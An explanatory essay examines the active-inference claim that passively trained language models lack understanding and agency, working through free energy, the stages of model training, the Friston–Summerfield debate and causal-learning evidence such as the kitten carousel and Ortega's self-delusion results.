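# Active inference and the claim that passively trained language models lack agency

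## Prediction, active inference and how language models are trained

Active inference is a theory of how brains, and perhaps living things in general, perceive and act. It holds that perception and action both serve to keep sensory signals in line with the organism's predictions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston mainly developed the theory, and psychologists, roboticists and philosophers have since taken it up. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also work by prediction, since they are trained to guess the next piece of a text. This similarity has led several proponents of active inference to ask what language models lack. Pezzulo and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, contrast the "passive models" of generative AI with the models that living organisms use, which have to capture and control the sensory consequences of action. The philosopher Andy Clark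 (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, also identifies action as the crucial missing ingredient.

Judging the comparison requires knowing what an active inference agent minimises, what a language model minimises in training, and at which stages of development a current AI system's outputs affect what it receives next.

As Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024) recount in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in 1866 that perception is unconscious inference, and Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned the idea into a model of the visual cortex in 1999. Friston proposed the free energy principle in the mid-2000s, using a quantity that Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators had brought into machine learning. He and his colleagues then extended the account from perception to action.

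### Two ways to remove a prediction error

Predictive processing is the view that brains perceive by predicting their sensory input and correcting the errors. Its best-known mechanism is predictive coding, in which higher levels of the cortex send predictions down to lower levels, which subtract them from the incoming signal. The remainder, called the prediction error, travels back up and adjusts the higher levels' expectations. On this account, a person sees a cat when the brain settles on a cat as the guess about the scene that leaves the least error.

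When its predictions disagree with the data, an observer of this kind can only revise the predictions. In active inference, it can also act so that the next data agree. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that the weather has turned, and can also put on a coat. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) uses a similar example, a creature that assigns nearly all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C, and concludes that "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true".

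Active inference applies this even to simple movements, such as raising an arm. On this account, the brain predicts the sensations the arm would send if it were already raised, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. Textbooks usually describe the motor system as issuing commands to the muscles instead. Active inference explains autonomic control the same way it explains movement, but with predictions about the inside of the body.

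The word "prediction" has two meanings here, which causes a fair amount of confusion. A weather forecaster gives up a prediction when it fails, whereas the body keeps its "prediction" of 37°C when the evidence goes against it, and uses energy to do so. Both predictions are probability distributions, so the same mathematics can describe them, but only the body's behaves like a preference.

One can also accept some of these ideas without the others. Predictive processing is a claim about brains, while the free energy principle is far broader. According to Ramstead's summary in *The Free Energy Principle* (2024), anything that exists as a distinct thing, including a rock or a society, will look to an outside observer as if it minimises variational free energy. He treats the principle as mathematics that no experiment could falsify, though experiments can test the specific models that researchers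 build with it. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) derives a version of active inference without the principle. An argument about what language models lack may therefore rest on a fairly modest claim about prediction and action, or on a very large one about existence.

### Surprise and free energy

All these accounts center on the generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. Its prior gives the probability of each possible cause before any observation, and its likelihood gives the probability of each observation given a particular cause. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the probability of each combination of cause and observation.

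The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. An observation that was certain has a surprise of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office, which is improbable and so has high surprise. The term is technical and does not imply that anyone feels surprised.

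For a realistic model, surprise is hard to compute. The probability of an observation is a sum over every combination of causes that could have produced it, and thirty yes-or-no causes already give more than a billion combinations. Variational free energy gets around the sum. Take any provisional belief q about the hidden causes s, given an observation o, and score it as follows:

F = complexity − accuracy = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

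Complexity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the belief from the prior, which *The Criticality of Consciousness* describes as the degree to which observations "change one's beliefs". Accuracy is the log probability of the observation given each possible cause, averaged over causes weighted by their probability under q. A belief with low free energy therefore explains the data without moving further from the prior than the data warrant.

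The same quantity can be rearranged:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The last term is the surprise. The first is the distance between the provisional belief and the exact posterior, the belief given by Bayes' rule. This distance is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise and equals it when the belief matches the posterior, as *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) explains.

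For example, someone looks out in the morning and sees that the grass on a lawn is wet. The prior probability that it rained overnight is 0.2. Grass is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 after a dry night.

The total probability of wet grass is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats. Bayes' rule puts the posterior probability of rain at 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69. Here is the free energy of three beliefs the observer might hold after seeing the wet grass:

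| Belief that it rained | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (stays at the prior) | 0.00 | −1.86 | 1.86 |
| 0.69 (exact posterior) | 0.57 | −0.78 | 1.35 |
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 1.34 | −0.22 | 1.56 |

If an observer keeps their prior belief after seeing the wet grass, complexity is zero, but the belief explains the grass poorly. Jumping to near-certainty about the cause explains the grass well but adds more complexity than the evidence justifies. Free energy is lowest when the belief matches the posterior, where free energy equals surprise.

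Once the grass is wet, free energy can fall below 1.35 nats only if the observation changes, whatever the observer believes about the rain. Under the same model, dry grass has probability 0.74 and a surprise of 0.30 nats, so an observer able to dry the lawn could lower the surprise from 1.35 to 0.30. The example includes no reason to want dry grass except that it is more probable. Perception can therefore only close the gap between free energy and surprise, while action can lower the surprise itself.

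Someone who dries a lawn is responding to an observation they have already made. Choosing between plans is harder because their results haven't been observed yet. Active inference therefore compares plans using an additional score, expected free energy, which also favors plans that are expected to provide information.

All of this presupposes a boundary between observer and world. In active inference, that boundary is a Markov blanket, the set of sensory and active states that statistically separates a system's internal states from the outside. In a bacterial cell, for example, the internal states include its metabolism and the proteins that relay signals, while nutrients in the surrounding water are external states. Receptors on the cell's surface are sensory states, because the nutrients affect them and they affect the interior. The motors that turn the cell's tail are active states, because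 the interior affects them and they move the cell, which changes which nutrients reach the receptors. In the idealised version, external states do not act directly on active states, and internal states do not act directly on sensory states. Someone who knew the full state of the blanket would therefore learn nothing more about the interior by measuring the water. Real membranes leak, so actual cells fit this description only approximately. Influence runs in a loop from the outside to the receptors, through the interior to the motors, and back to the outside, and this loop matters for the later argument.

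### What a language model minimises in training

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training the actual next token is known, because the text already exists, and the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave that token. This is surprise as defined above. If the text is "This morning the grass was wet" and the model gave "wet" a probability of 0.26, the loss on that token is 1.35 nats, the same as for the observer at the window. A training step then adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that it gives "wet" a higher probability in similar contexts. If the probability rose to 0.30, the loss would fall to 1.20 nats.

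There is one minor technical difference. An ordinary language model computes the probability of the next token directly, so its training can lower surprise itself, without a provisional belief about hidden causes or an upper bound on surprise. Other kinds of machine-learning model do need a bound, and their designers use the evidence lower bound, which is variational free energy with the sign reversed.

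According to *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), an organism can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs about the current situation (perception), the parameters of its generative model (learning), or the world (action). Next-token training is learning in this sense. A trained model also updates its predictions as it reads a prompt, with its weights fixed, which could be compared to perception. Nothing in the training objective corresponds to action.

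Levine splits a language model's training loss, its average surprise, into two terms. The first is the divergence between the true distribution of human writing and the model's distribution, which training reduces. The second is the entropy of human writing, its irreducible unpredictability, which Levine describes as a constant the model cannot affect. It is constant because the text has already been written. If the model had given "dry" a probability of 0.9 when the recorded word was "wet", training would penalise the model and still supply "wet" as context for the next guess, because even a confident prediction does not change the text. An active inference agent, by contrast, can alter the distribution its observations come from, as the lawn-drying observer did.

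Kenny, who is sympathetic to the comparison, likens the way an organism must forecast what it will sense next to the way a language model forecasts text. He also identifies a second difference. A language model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, while an organism's depend on its history and a standing requirement that its future sensations be those typical of its steady state. That requirement turns a forecast into something like a goal. A model trained only on recorded text has no such goal for its own condition, though it may predict very well what other people's goals will lead them to write.

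### Base model, post-training and tool loop

So far, "language model" has meant a model that has completed only the first stage of training. Almost nobody uses a model in that form, so to judge whether a current system is passive, we have to consider each stage of its training separately.

In pre-training, developers train a model on a very large body of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and most of the field call the result a base model. It continues text and does little else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training, notes that a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with a question about the capital of Germany. This is presumably because lists of quiz questions are common in the data. Pre-training is passive in the strict sense that the model learns from a fixed record that its own actions did not influence.

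Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations of good responses. This changes its behaviour a great deal, since it now answers questions instead of extending them. But the training is still passive, because the demonstrations are also a fixed record.

In reinforcement-learning post-training, by contrast, the model produces an output, something scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model, called the reward model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the reward model learns from thousands of human rankings of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a program that checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or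 by running tests on code. Either way, the model's own actions produce the data it learns from, so trying a different proof can lead to a different score.

Direct preference optimisation is a borderline case. This method is related to learning from human feedback but takes less compute, and it skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly on pairs of ranked answers. The model's behaviour shapes its training data if the pairs are its own recent answers, but the training is passive if they come from a fixed file of another model's answers.

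Training tasks also vary in how much of a world the model can act on. When the model gives a single answer to a single question, the only consequence is a numerical score. When developers train it on tasks with tools, it might run a command, read the error message, edit a file and run the command again before receiving any score, so it sees the consequences of its actions during the task.

Reinforcement learning still differs from active inference. Reward replaces prediction as the objective, and a model can earn reward without any explicit requirement to forecast what its environment will do. The two are closer than this suggests, because Levine shows that any bounded score on observations can be rewritten, up to a constant, as the logarithm of a goal distribution. Seeking reward then becomes seeking observations that are unsurprising under that distribution. But active inference also gives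 separate credit for gaining information, which this rewriting does not supply.

The last component is the tool loop, which is part of how models are used more than how they are trained. Levine notes that the first chatbots responded to a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web and write and run code. Software around the model carries out the actions specified in its output and adds the results to the text the model reads next. A model asked to repair a program might run the tests, open the file named in the error message, change a line and run the tests again. Each new observation depends on the previous action. Kulveit, in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, had identified the lack of such a tight loop as the main way language models departed from active inference. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so new information lasts only as long as the text that records it.

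| Stage | What comes in | Do the model's outputs affect it? | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (gives the base model) | Recorded text | No | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Recorded demonstrations | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning post-training | Scores for its own outputs, sometimes tool results | Yes | Yes |
| Tool loop in use | Results of its own tool calls | Yes | Normally not |

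The word "passive" therefore describes the first two rows and is wrong about the others. It can also be true of a training method but not of the finished system, because a model trained only passively can still be put in a tool loop. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports such a case, in which a base model was tested as a coding agent after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. It solved 61.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in software projects, at the first attempt, and 23.0% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning left the SWE-bench figure at 60.4%, though according to the paper so short a run could not measure any gain. Imitating recorded demonstrations had been enough to make the model fairly competent on SWE-bench Verified, but it did rather poorly on Terminal-Bench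 2.1.

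## The argument that passive language models do not understand or act

Active inference theorists mostly grant that language models perform well. They object to how the models learned, and argue that a system that learned that way would lack something however good its output. The best-known statement of this objection is *Generating meaning*, the 2024 article by Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Clark and Friston. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that organisms keep testing their best models of the world by intervening in it, and that this testing is "essential to the development of genuine understanding".

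The rest of the argument is spread over several texts, by overlapping groups of people who do not all want the same conclusion. Put together as numbered premises, it looks like this:

1. To understand the world, a system needs a model of the consequences of its own actions.
2. It can learn such a model only by acting.
3. To be an agent, a system must choose among possible futures by the information and the preferred outcomes it expects from each.
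4. Preferences that really belong to a system must come from a stake in its own persistence.
5. Passively trained language models have no such model, make no such choices and have no such stake.
6. They therefore lack understanding, agency or general intelligence.

The last line combines three claims that rest on different premises. If premises 1 and 2 are right, a passively trained model lacks understanding even if it has preferences. The claim that it is not an agent also needs the premises about choice and persistence. None of the premises is about general intelligence, so the claim that the model lacks it requires a further assumption, such as that only agents can be generally intelligent.

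### Understanding and the effects of action

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, imagine someone asking a robot to pass a cup and to be careful because it is fragile. To do this well, the robot needs what they call a world model. It consists of hidden states of the environment, such as how thin the cup is, and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the robot's action:

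p(next state | present state, action)

Squeezing a thin cup hard makes "broken" a probable next state, while holding it lightly does not. A base model's training has no counterpart to the action in this formula. The model may well learn from its training text that people handle fragile things gently, but none of that text results from the model's own actions.

Whether this amounts to a lack of understanding depends on what "understanding" means, and the theorists use the word in more than one way. Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, treat machine understanding as the ability to explain one's own behaviour. They describe a system that uses a model of the world to choose a plan and a higher-level model to predict which plan it will choose. A robot could predict how hard a grip breaks a cup and still be unable to explain why it gripped hard. The highlights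 of *Generating meaning*, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning* (2024), instead tie understanding to a "sense of mattering" that organisms get from purposeful interaction.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, ask whether a book about carpentry enables an AI to know how to make a chair. A language model might give excellent written instructions for the joints, but it could not have learned from the book that its own saw cuts drift to the left. Premise 1 looks doubtful if understanding means giving correct and flexible answers. If understanding instead means practical knowledge of what one's own actions do, the premise is close to true by definition, and we learn less from it about what a language model can get right.

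Premise 2 concerns how a system acquires its model, and some evidence on this comes from child development. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Montessori education that Clark co-wrote, describes an experiment with three-month-old infants, who cannot yet grasp objects well and do not understand other people's goal-directed actions. Once the infants had handled toys with the help of small Velcro mittens, they recognised the same action when an experimenter with similar mittens performed it. Acting thus taught the infants something they had not yet learned by watching adults, but this falls well short of showing that only acting could teach it, to infants or to anything else.

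Some of the evidence in *Grounded world models* even counts against a strict reading of the premise. Pezzulo and colleagues analysed recordings of 109 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* while it was unable to move. Even without feedback from the environment, the worm's neural activity passed through seven distinct states, corresponding to forward motion, slowing, several kinds of reversal and turns to either side. Pezzulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the worm has a largely ready-made model of its own movements. In other animals, the grid cells that supply a coordinate system for navigation can show their typical activity before the animal has ever navigated. On their account, action then calibrates these systems against the world.

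An animal therefore inherits part of its model instead of learning all of it by acting. A defender of the argument could reply that evolution built the inherited part through ancestors whose actions affected whether they survived. But then the premise only requires that somebody acted, and the people who wrote a language model's training text had acted too.

### Choice, need and agency

A thermostat acts on its surroundings, but it does not compare possible futures, so it is not an agent in the sense of premise 3. A doctor who orders a blood test before deciding on a treatment is an agent in this sense, because the doctor chooses the test for the information it will provide. Friston gave a definition of this kind in *Karl's Corner* (2025), an interview on the website of VERSES AI, a company that was developing active-inference software. He said that an agent selects actions according to the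 outcomes and information they will bring, which it can do only if its generative model includes the consequences of those actions.

*Shared worlds, shared minds* adds that an agent must be able to tell which events it caused. Even simple animals have a mechanism for this, called corollary discharge. When the brain issues a motor command, it also sends a copy, or a prediction of the result, to the sensory systems, which cancel the part of the input caused by the movement. This helps explain why a room seems to stay still when one's eyes move across it. Pezzulo and his co-authors see this separation of self from world as a first step towards agency.

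Premise 4 concerns where an agent's preferences come from. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, an animal's brain infers needs such as thirst, cold or fatigue from signals inside the body, then corrects them through responses that range from sweating to looking for shelter. These responses succeed or fail according to their effect on the animal's own condition. A language model trained on coding tasks gets a high score for passing tests because its developers decided that passing tests is good. If it fails them, the only consequence for the model is an adjustment to its weights.

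Even sympathetic authors are unsure that preferences need a biological source. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) argues that the drive to minimise expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's intrinsic norm. On that view, a machine could have preferences of its own without needing food or warmth. The paper also considers the objection that such a machine would only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that real autonomy might require a material body.

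### What "passive" covers

Premise 5 is a factual claim about AI systems, so it can go out of date. In August 2025 Pezzulo, Parr and Friston wrote that training "almost exclusively uses passive methodologies without intrinsic goals or agency". They said the models cannot choose what to read or ignore and have no intentions. In the same article, they list agents that search the web and fine-tuning through human feedback as developments to expect in future systems, though they note that many of these developments were already underway. By then, developers had been fine-tuning chatbots on human feedback for years. Di Paolo and colleagues similarly describe ChatGPT's training as filling in missing stretches of text and receiving a score for accuracy. This loosely describes pre-training and leaves out most of the training that follows.

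*Grounded world models* is more careful. Pezzulo and colleagues call training passive when someone other than the learner selects and curates the data, and they acknowledge that a more interactive, typically much shorter stage can follow. This is broader than defining passive training as learning from a fixed record that the learner's actions did not influence. Reinforcement learning with tools can be passive under the broader definition but not the narrower one.

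Suppose developers train a model by giving it ten thousand software faults to repair, and the model decides which files to open and which tests to run. Its actions determine the error messages it sees, so it is not learning from a fixed record. But the developers chose the faults, and the model could not choose a different kind of problem to learn more. A child in a Montessori classroom can choose what to work on, though only from the materials a teacher has put on the shelves.

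By 2026, the criticism had become that training is "predominantly passive", with autonomous action coming late and making up little of it. That may be fair, but it concerns how much of training involves action, and it doesn't support the claim that language models have no experience of acting.

### How far each text goes

The authors differ a good deal in what they conclude and how firmly.

| Text | Conclusion | How firmly |
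|---|---|---|
| *Generating meaning* (2024) | Testing models by intervening in the world is essential to genuine understanding | Stated as a necessity |
| Di Paolo and colleagues (2024) | Current language models do not appear to have true understanding | Tentative, with no commitment on their cognitive status |
| *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025) | Current models have no intentions | Flat on intentions, but leaves understanding as an open question |
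| Friston's interview with VERSES AI (2025) | All large language models lack something that agency requires | Flat, though about models "at the moment" |
| *Grounded world models* (2026) | Current systems lack many features of biological learning | Unsure which of those features are essential |

*Shared worlds, shared minds* contains the most significant concession. It compares three routes to future robots and other embodied AI. The first continues the current practice of training models passively on large collections of human data, and adds video, demonstrations and simulation. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston grant that for many jobs, such as clearing a house, it may not matter how a robot learned or whether it understands anything. They also grant that "agency may be unnecessary" if the data are large and diverse enough, because the data could cover every relevant contingency. However, they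 caution that a system restricted to human data may never get beyond what humans know and express.

The second route is to have AI systems learn by acting. The article's example is a digital sports coach that learns from experience which advice improves an athlete's performance. Such a system could discover strategies no person had thought of. But learning in the physical world is slow and costly, machinery wears out, and people have fewer opportunities to oversee what the system learns. The third route keeps people involved throughout, much as a footballer learns to pass among teammates who are ready to receive the ball. The hope is that systems trained this way would share human norms from the start, though the article calls the approach largely unexplored.

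If the concession about data is right, premise 2 fails as a general requirement. The case for acting would then be that a system learns more efficiently by acting and can eventually learn more. That seems quite plausible, and experiments can at least measure it. The coach example also shows that the second route does not require a body. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code already takes a language model part of the way along that route.

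Other authors also hedge. Di Paolo and colleagues write that one cannot say disembodied systems "could never achieve understanding or agency in some sense". They add that even if language models turned out to be genuine cognitive agents, this would do little to undermine their account of human cognition, because the models' understanding would still be based on the experience of embodied people. Pezzulo and colleagues think active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space, and say it is unclear whether predominantly passive training will ever run into fundamental limits.

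Claims about general intelligence are rarer and mostly come from other sources. In the VERSES AI interview, Friston said that all large language models lack a "future pointing aspect" and contrasted them with the "generalized artificial intelligence that we aspire to", which would have authentic agency. If general intelligence requires agency, and no language model has agency, then no language model is generally intelligent at present, and more text prediction alone would not change that. Friston did not say, however, that a language model could never become generally intelligent.

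In *Narrow and general intelligence*, an editorial that Friston co-signed, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) report that many of the editors believe the general scope of human intelligence arises from the need to maintain the homeostasis of life. They cite two of Friston's papers for this view but don't specify which of the five editors hold it. This possible link between staying alive and general intelligence concerns where human intelligence came from. It would rule out generally intelligent machines without a stake in survival only if nothing else could produce intelligence of the same scope, and the editors give no argument for that.

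One can also define general intelligence to include agency. *Beyond the Engine* (Macrine, 2026) describes the defining challenge of artificial general intelligence research as building systems with autonomous agency, rather than ones that merely produce sophisticated outputs. On that definition, a system could match people at every intellectual task and still not qualify. Someone who defines general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do would need separate evidence that a lack of agency limits that range.

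### The debate with Summerfield

On 12 May 2026 Friston debated these questions with Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford and research director at the UK's AI Security Institute. The British Neuroscience Association's programme, *Neuro AI*, lists the debate as "Information is all you need?". The association's report, *AI and the Brain 2026* (2026), calls it lively but does not cover the arguments or mention a vote. For both, readers have to rely on The Agora Collective's *What is Fundamental Intelligence?*, a newsletter article that largely paraphrases the two speakers.

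According to that article, Friston called current AI fundamentally passive. It predicts well, but it does not act on the world to bring about the states it predicts. He also objected to the hardware, because conventional chips separate memory from processing and spend most of their energy moving data between them. The two complaints are separate, since a passively trained model would be just as passive on a more brain-like chip.

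Summerfield regarded language models as incomplete, whereas Friston thought their design was wrong in principle. Summerfield started from what the world requires of any intelligent system. For example, time runs in one direction, so a system has to carry information from the past into the present. The transformer, the design behind the major language models, does this to a degree because it can retrieve relevant earlier text by its content. According to The Agora Collective, Summerfield thought the models lacked embodiment, active information-seeking, richer memory and the capacity to model other agents.

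Friston would presumably agree with much of that list, but he and Summerfield differ over the remedy. A language model in a tool loop is a good test of the difference. Summerfield would see giving the model tools, goals and memory as progress towards the missing abilities, while Friston would not consider it enough if the model still had no way to choose actions for what they would reveal. Kulveit, who holds that language models fit the active inference paradigm apart from the missing feedback loop, is closer to Summerfield.

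Summerfield also pointed out that reinforcement learning was producing the most transformative AI systems. Friston answered that reward is secondary because it only reflects prior beliefs about preferred states. Levine's rewriting of bounded scores as goal distributions supports Friston on the formal point. But Friston's answer weakens premise 4, because if preferences are just priors, a developer can install them through reward, and it becomes harder to insist that they must come from a stake in survival. Friston could still say, correctly, that a model can earn reward without representing what the reward was for, but this would have to be checked for each model.

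The audience voted for Summerfield's view that the structure of the world is the right starting point for building intelligence, though the Agora Collective gives no count. The vote doesn't show whether the audience thought language models are passive, because that wasn't the question.

### Friston's position at VERSES

Friston has served as chief scientist of VERSES AI, a Vancouver company that sold software based on active inference. On 18 June 2026, five weeks after the debate, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations. On 9 July the company reported that its chief financial officer and interim chief executive had resigned, and that it might not find a deal that would let it keep operating.

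The post gave him a financial interest in the comparison with language models. The Deep Dive's *Verses AI Extends Exclusive Contract With Karl Friston*, an article sponsored by VERSES, describes an exclusive multi-year contract with performance-based incentives. The company's main product was a platform called Genius. VERSES AI's *Karl Friston on Intelligence in the Age of Agents* advertised a talk with him that would cover how Genius "Stands Apart from LLMs". As late as April 2026, the company was extending a contract with an investment firm for which it had built an active-inference model of financial markets, according to VERSES AI's *VERSES® Expands Commercial Relationship with Major Global Investment Firm* (2026).

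His academic papers do not always show the connection. *Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023) lists the VERSES Research Lab among his affiliations. *Shared worlds, shared minds* and the January 2026 editorial list only University College London. Markose and colleagues declare that they worked without commercial or financial relationships that could be construed as a conflict of interest.

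All this is a reason for some caution about what Friston said in VERSES's own publicity, where he made his most categorical statement about language models. But the fact that it appeared there is only weak evidence that money shaped it, since people generally speak more loosely in interviews than in journals. His ties to the company also don't affect whether the premises are true. He proposed the free energy principle in the mid-2000s, long before he worked for VERSES, and Pezzulo and colleagues, writing from universities and a public research council, make much the same case about passive training in a 2026 paper that he did not co-write. The end of the company's AI research doesn't refute the theory either, because a firm can fail to find enough customers or investors for reasons unrelated to whether its science is right.

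## Whether recorded data can teach the effects of action

Much of the case against passive training rests on the second premise, that a system can learn what its actions do only by acting. Pezzulo and colleagues support this premise in *Shared worlds, shared minds* by arguing that an agent that generates its own experiences can infer causal structure, which goes beyond the statistical patterns in a curated dataset. Their argument has a solid mathematical basis, since frequencies alone usually don't determine what causes what. A learner that copies a record of other people's actions can therefore go badly wrong, but whether it does depends mostly on what the record includes and little on who acted.

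### Observing an action and performing it

In the earlier lawn example, an observer who sees wet grass in the morning should raise the probability of overnight rain from 0.2 to 0.69. Now suppose the observer wets the grass with a hose. The grass is just as wet, but it is no longer evidence about the weather, and the probability of rain stays at 0.2:

P(rain | wet grass) = 0.69

P(rain | do(wet grass)) = 0.2

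The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. In the first line, the observer conditions on the wet grass, treating it as evidence of its usual causes. In the second, the observer intervenes, so the wetness no longer depends on those causes but still has its usual effects, and shoes get wet in both cases.

From a long table of mornings recording whether it had rained and whether the grass was wet, a learner could estimate very accurately how likely it is to have rained when the grass is wet. It could not learn from the table how likely rain is when someone wets the grass with a hose. The same frequencies would arise in a world where wet grass causes rain, and in that world using the hose would raise the probability of rain to 0.69. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite a general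 theorem that observations are almost always insufficient to identify all the causal relations in an environment.

Someone could find out whether wetting the lawn causes rain by hosing it on evenings picked by coin toss, then checking whether it rained more often on those nights. A learner would learn as much from a stranger's notes on a hundred random hosings as from a hundred of its own, because the result doesn't depend on who holds the hose, provided the notes record which nights the stranger chose.

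### An expert who knows where the prize is

People usually choose their actions based on what they know rather than at random, and a record of those actions may leave that knowledge out. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) worked out what happens when a model learns by predicting such a record and then acts for itself. In their example, one box holds a prize and another a frog, and an expert always opens the one with the prize. They note that the problem remains if the expert sometimes errs, so the version below uses doors and an expert who is right 95% of the time.

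A prize is behind the left or the right door, at even odds. Someone tells the expert where it is. The record lists which door the expert opened and whether the prize was there, but not what the expert had heard. A model trained on many such games, on seeing the expert choose the left door, should give the following probability that the prize is behind it:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

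This is correct for a spectator. When the model plays, however, it has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each door a probability of 0.5 as the expert's next move and picks the left one at random. If it then treats "left" as it would treat the expert's choice, it again gives a probability of 0.95 that the prize is there. The true probability is 0.5, because the model made this choice without the expert's knowledge. It would have given the right-hand door the same 0.95 if it had picked that one. Ortega and his co-authors call this a self-delusion.

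With a single door, the error lasts only until the door opens, but over many rounds it can do more damage. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-lever slot machine. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by pulling lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss counts against lever 3 by a factor of three, but if the model treats the pull as an expert's, the pull counts in favour of lever 3 by a factor of six. The model then raises its probability that lever 3 is the best from 0.20 to 0.33, when it should have lowered it to 0.08. In two of the three sample runs the paper prints for a model of this kind, the model spent most of its twenty rounds on a wrong lever.

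The remedy is for the model to update its beliefs based on what an action leads to, but not on the fact that it took the action. In the door game, the model leaves the probability at 0.5 until it sees what is behind the door. On the slot machine, it lowers its estimate for lever 3 after the loss and tries another lever. In all three sample runs with this rule, the model ended up mostly choosing the best lever. Ortega and his co-authors compare the rule to the corollary discharge described in the previous section, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

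Training a neural network to follow the rule requires a special method called counterfactual teaching. The network picks its own action and sees the result. The expert then shows what they would have done at that point, and the loss depends on how much probability the network had given to the expert's action. The expert must be available during training because the network keeps getting into situations that the expert never chose.

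If the network goes right where the recorded expert went left, a fixed archive can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with "right" can't show it either, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. More recordings don't help, since they would all leave out the same information. In 2021, Ortega and his co-authors considered learning to act from such archives an open problem, and thought that solving it required additional assumptions about the hidden information.

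This is probably the best argument for premise 2, and it applies to language models. A base model that guesses the subject's year of birth while writing a biography may continue as if a biographer had looked it up, because the writers in its training text usually had. But the argument depends on the expert having information that is missing from the record. If the record includes what the expert heard about the prize, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction and the delusion disappears. According to Ortega and colleagues, the delusion should also be negligible when the observations contain enough information about the task and the expert's intentions. They write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions", and people often write their reasons down.

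### The kitten carousel

The most famous biological evidence for the premise comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They reared kittens in the dark and, for eight weeks, put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and a mechanism carried the other around with it, so that the passenger received equivalent visual stimulation without walking. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow step on one side and what looks like a sheer drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so.

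In 1970, Hein and his colleagues tested whether being carried had made the carried kittens timid or sluggish. They let the same kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it was carried. It later passed the visual cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second, which a general reluctance to move would not explain.

Other researchers found the original result hard to replicate. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues suggested that Held and Hein's passive kittens had merely paid less attention to their surroundings. They had some passive kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Neither group walked, yet the attentive kittens in both could discriminate depth. The go-cart kittens controlled where they went, so the kittens that watched toy cars are the clearer evidence against Held and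 Hein. By the late 1970s, research on people wearing distorting prisms had already led to the general view that moving under their own power helps people adapt but isn't essential.

Even at face value, the carousel experiment does not test learning from records of actions, because the passenger kitten saw the room move but had no access to the commands the other kitten sent to its muscles. A programmer's log lists each command next to the output it produced. A language model that reads thousands of such logs is therefore in a better position than the passenger kitten, at least as far as commands are concerned.

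### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested the premise more directly. They asked whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments. In their simplest game, five variables, A to E, influenced one another through links that changed from game to game. The player first had five moves, enough to set each variable once and see how the others responded. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible. An expert program played a very large number of these games, and a neural network that made no moves of its own during training learned to predict the program's moves from the recordings.

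In the recordings, D never influenced E, either directly or through other variables. In the test, the network chose its own moves, and the strongest influence on E ran through D. It still earned close to the maximum reward. Its moves matched the optimal ones much more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest E so far or going by correlations. The network had learned a way to find and use causal links, since it can't have memorized one that was absent from its training data.

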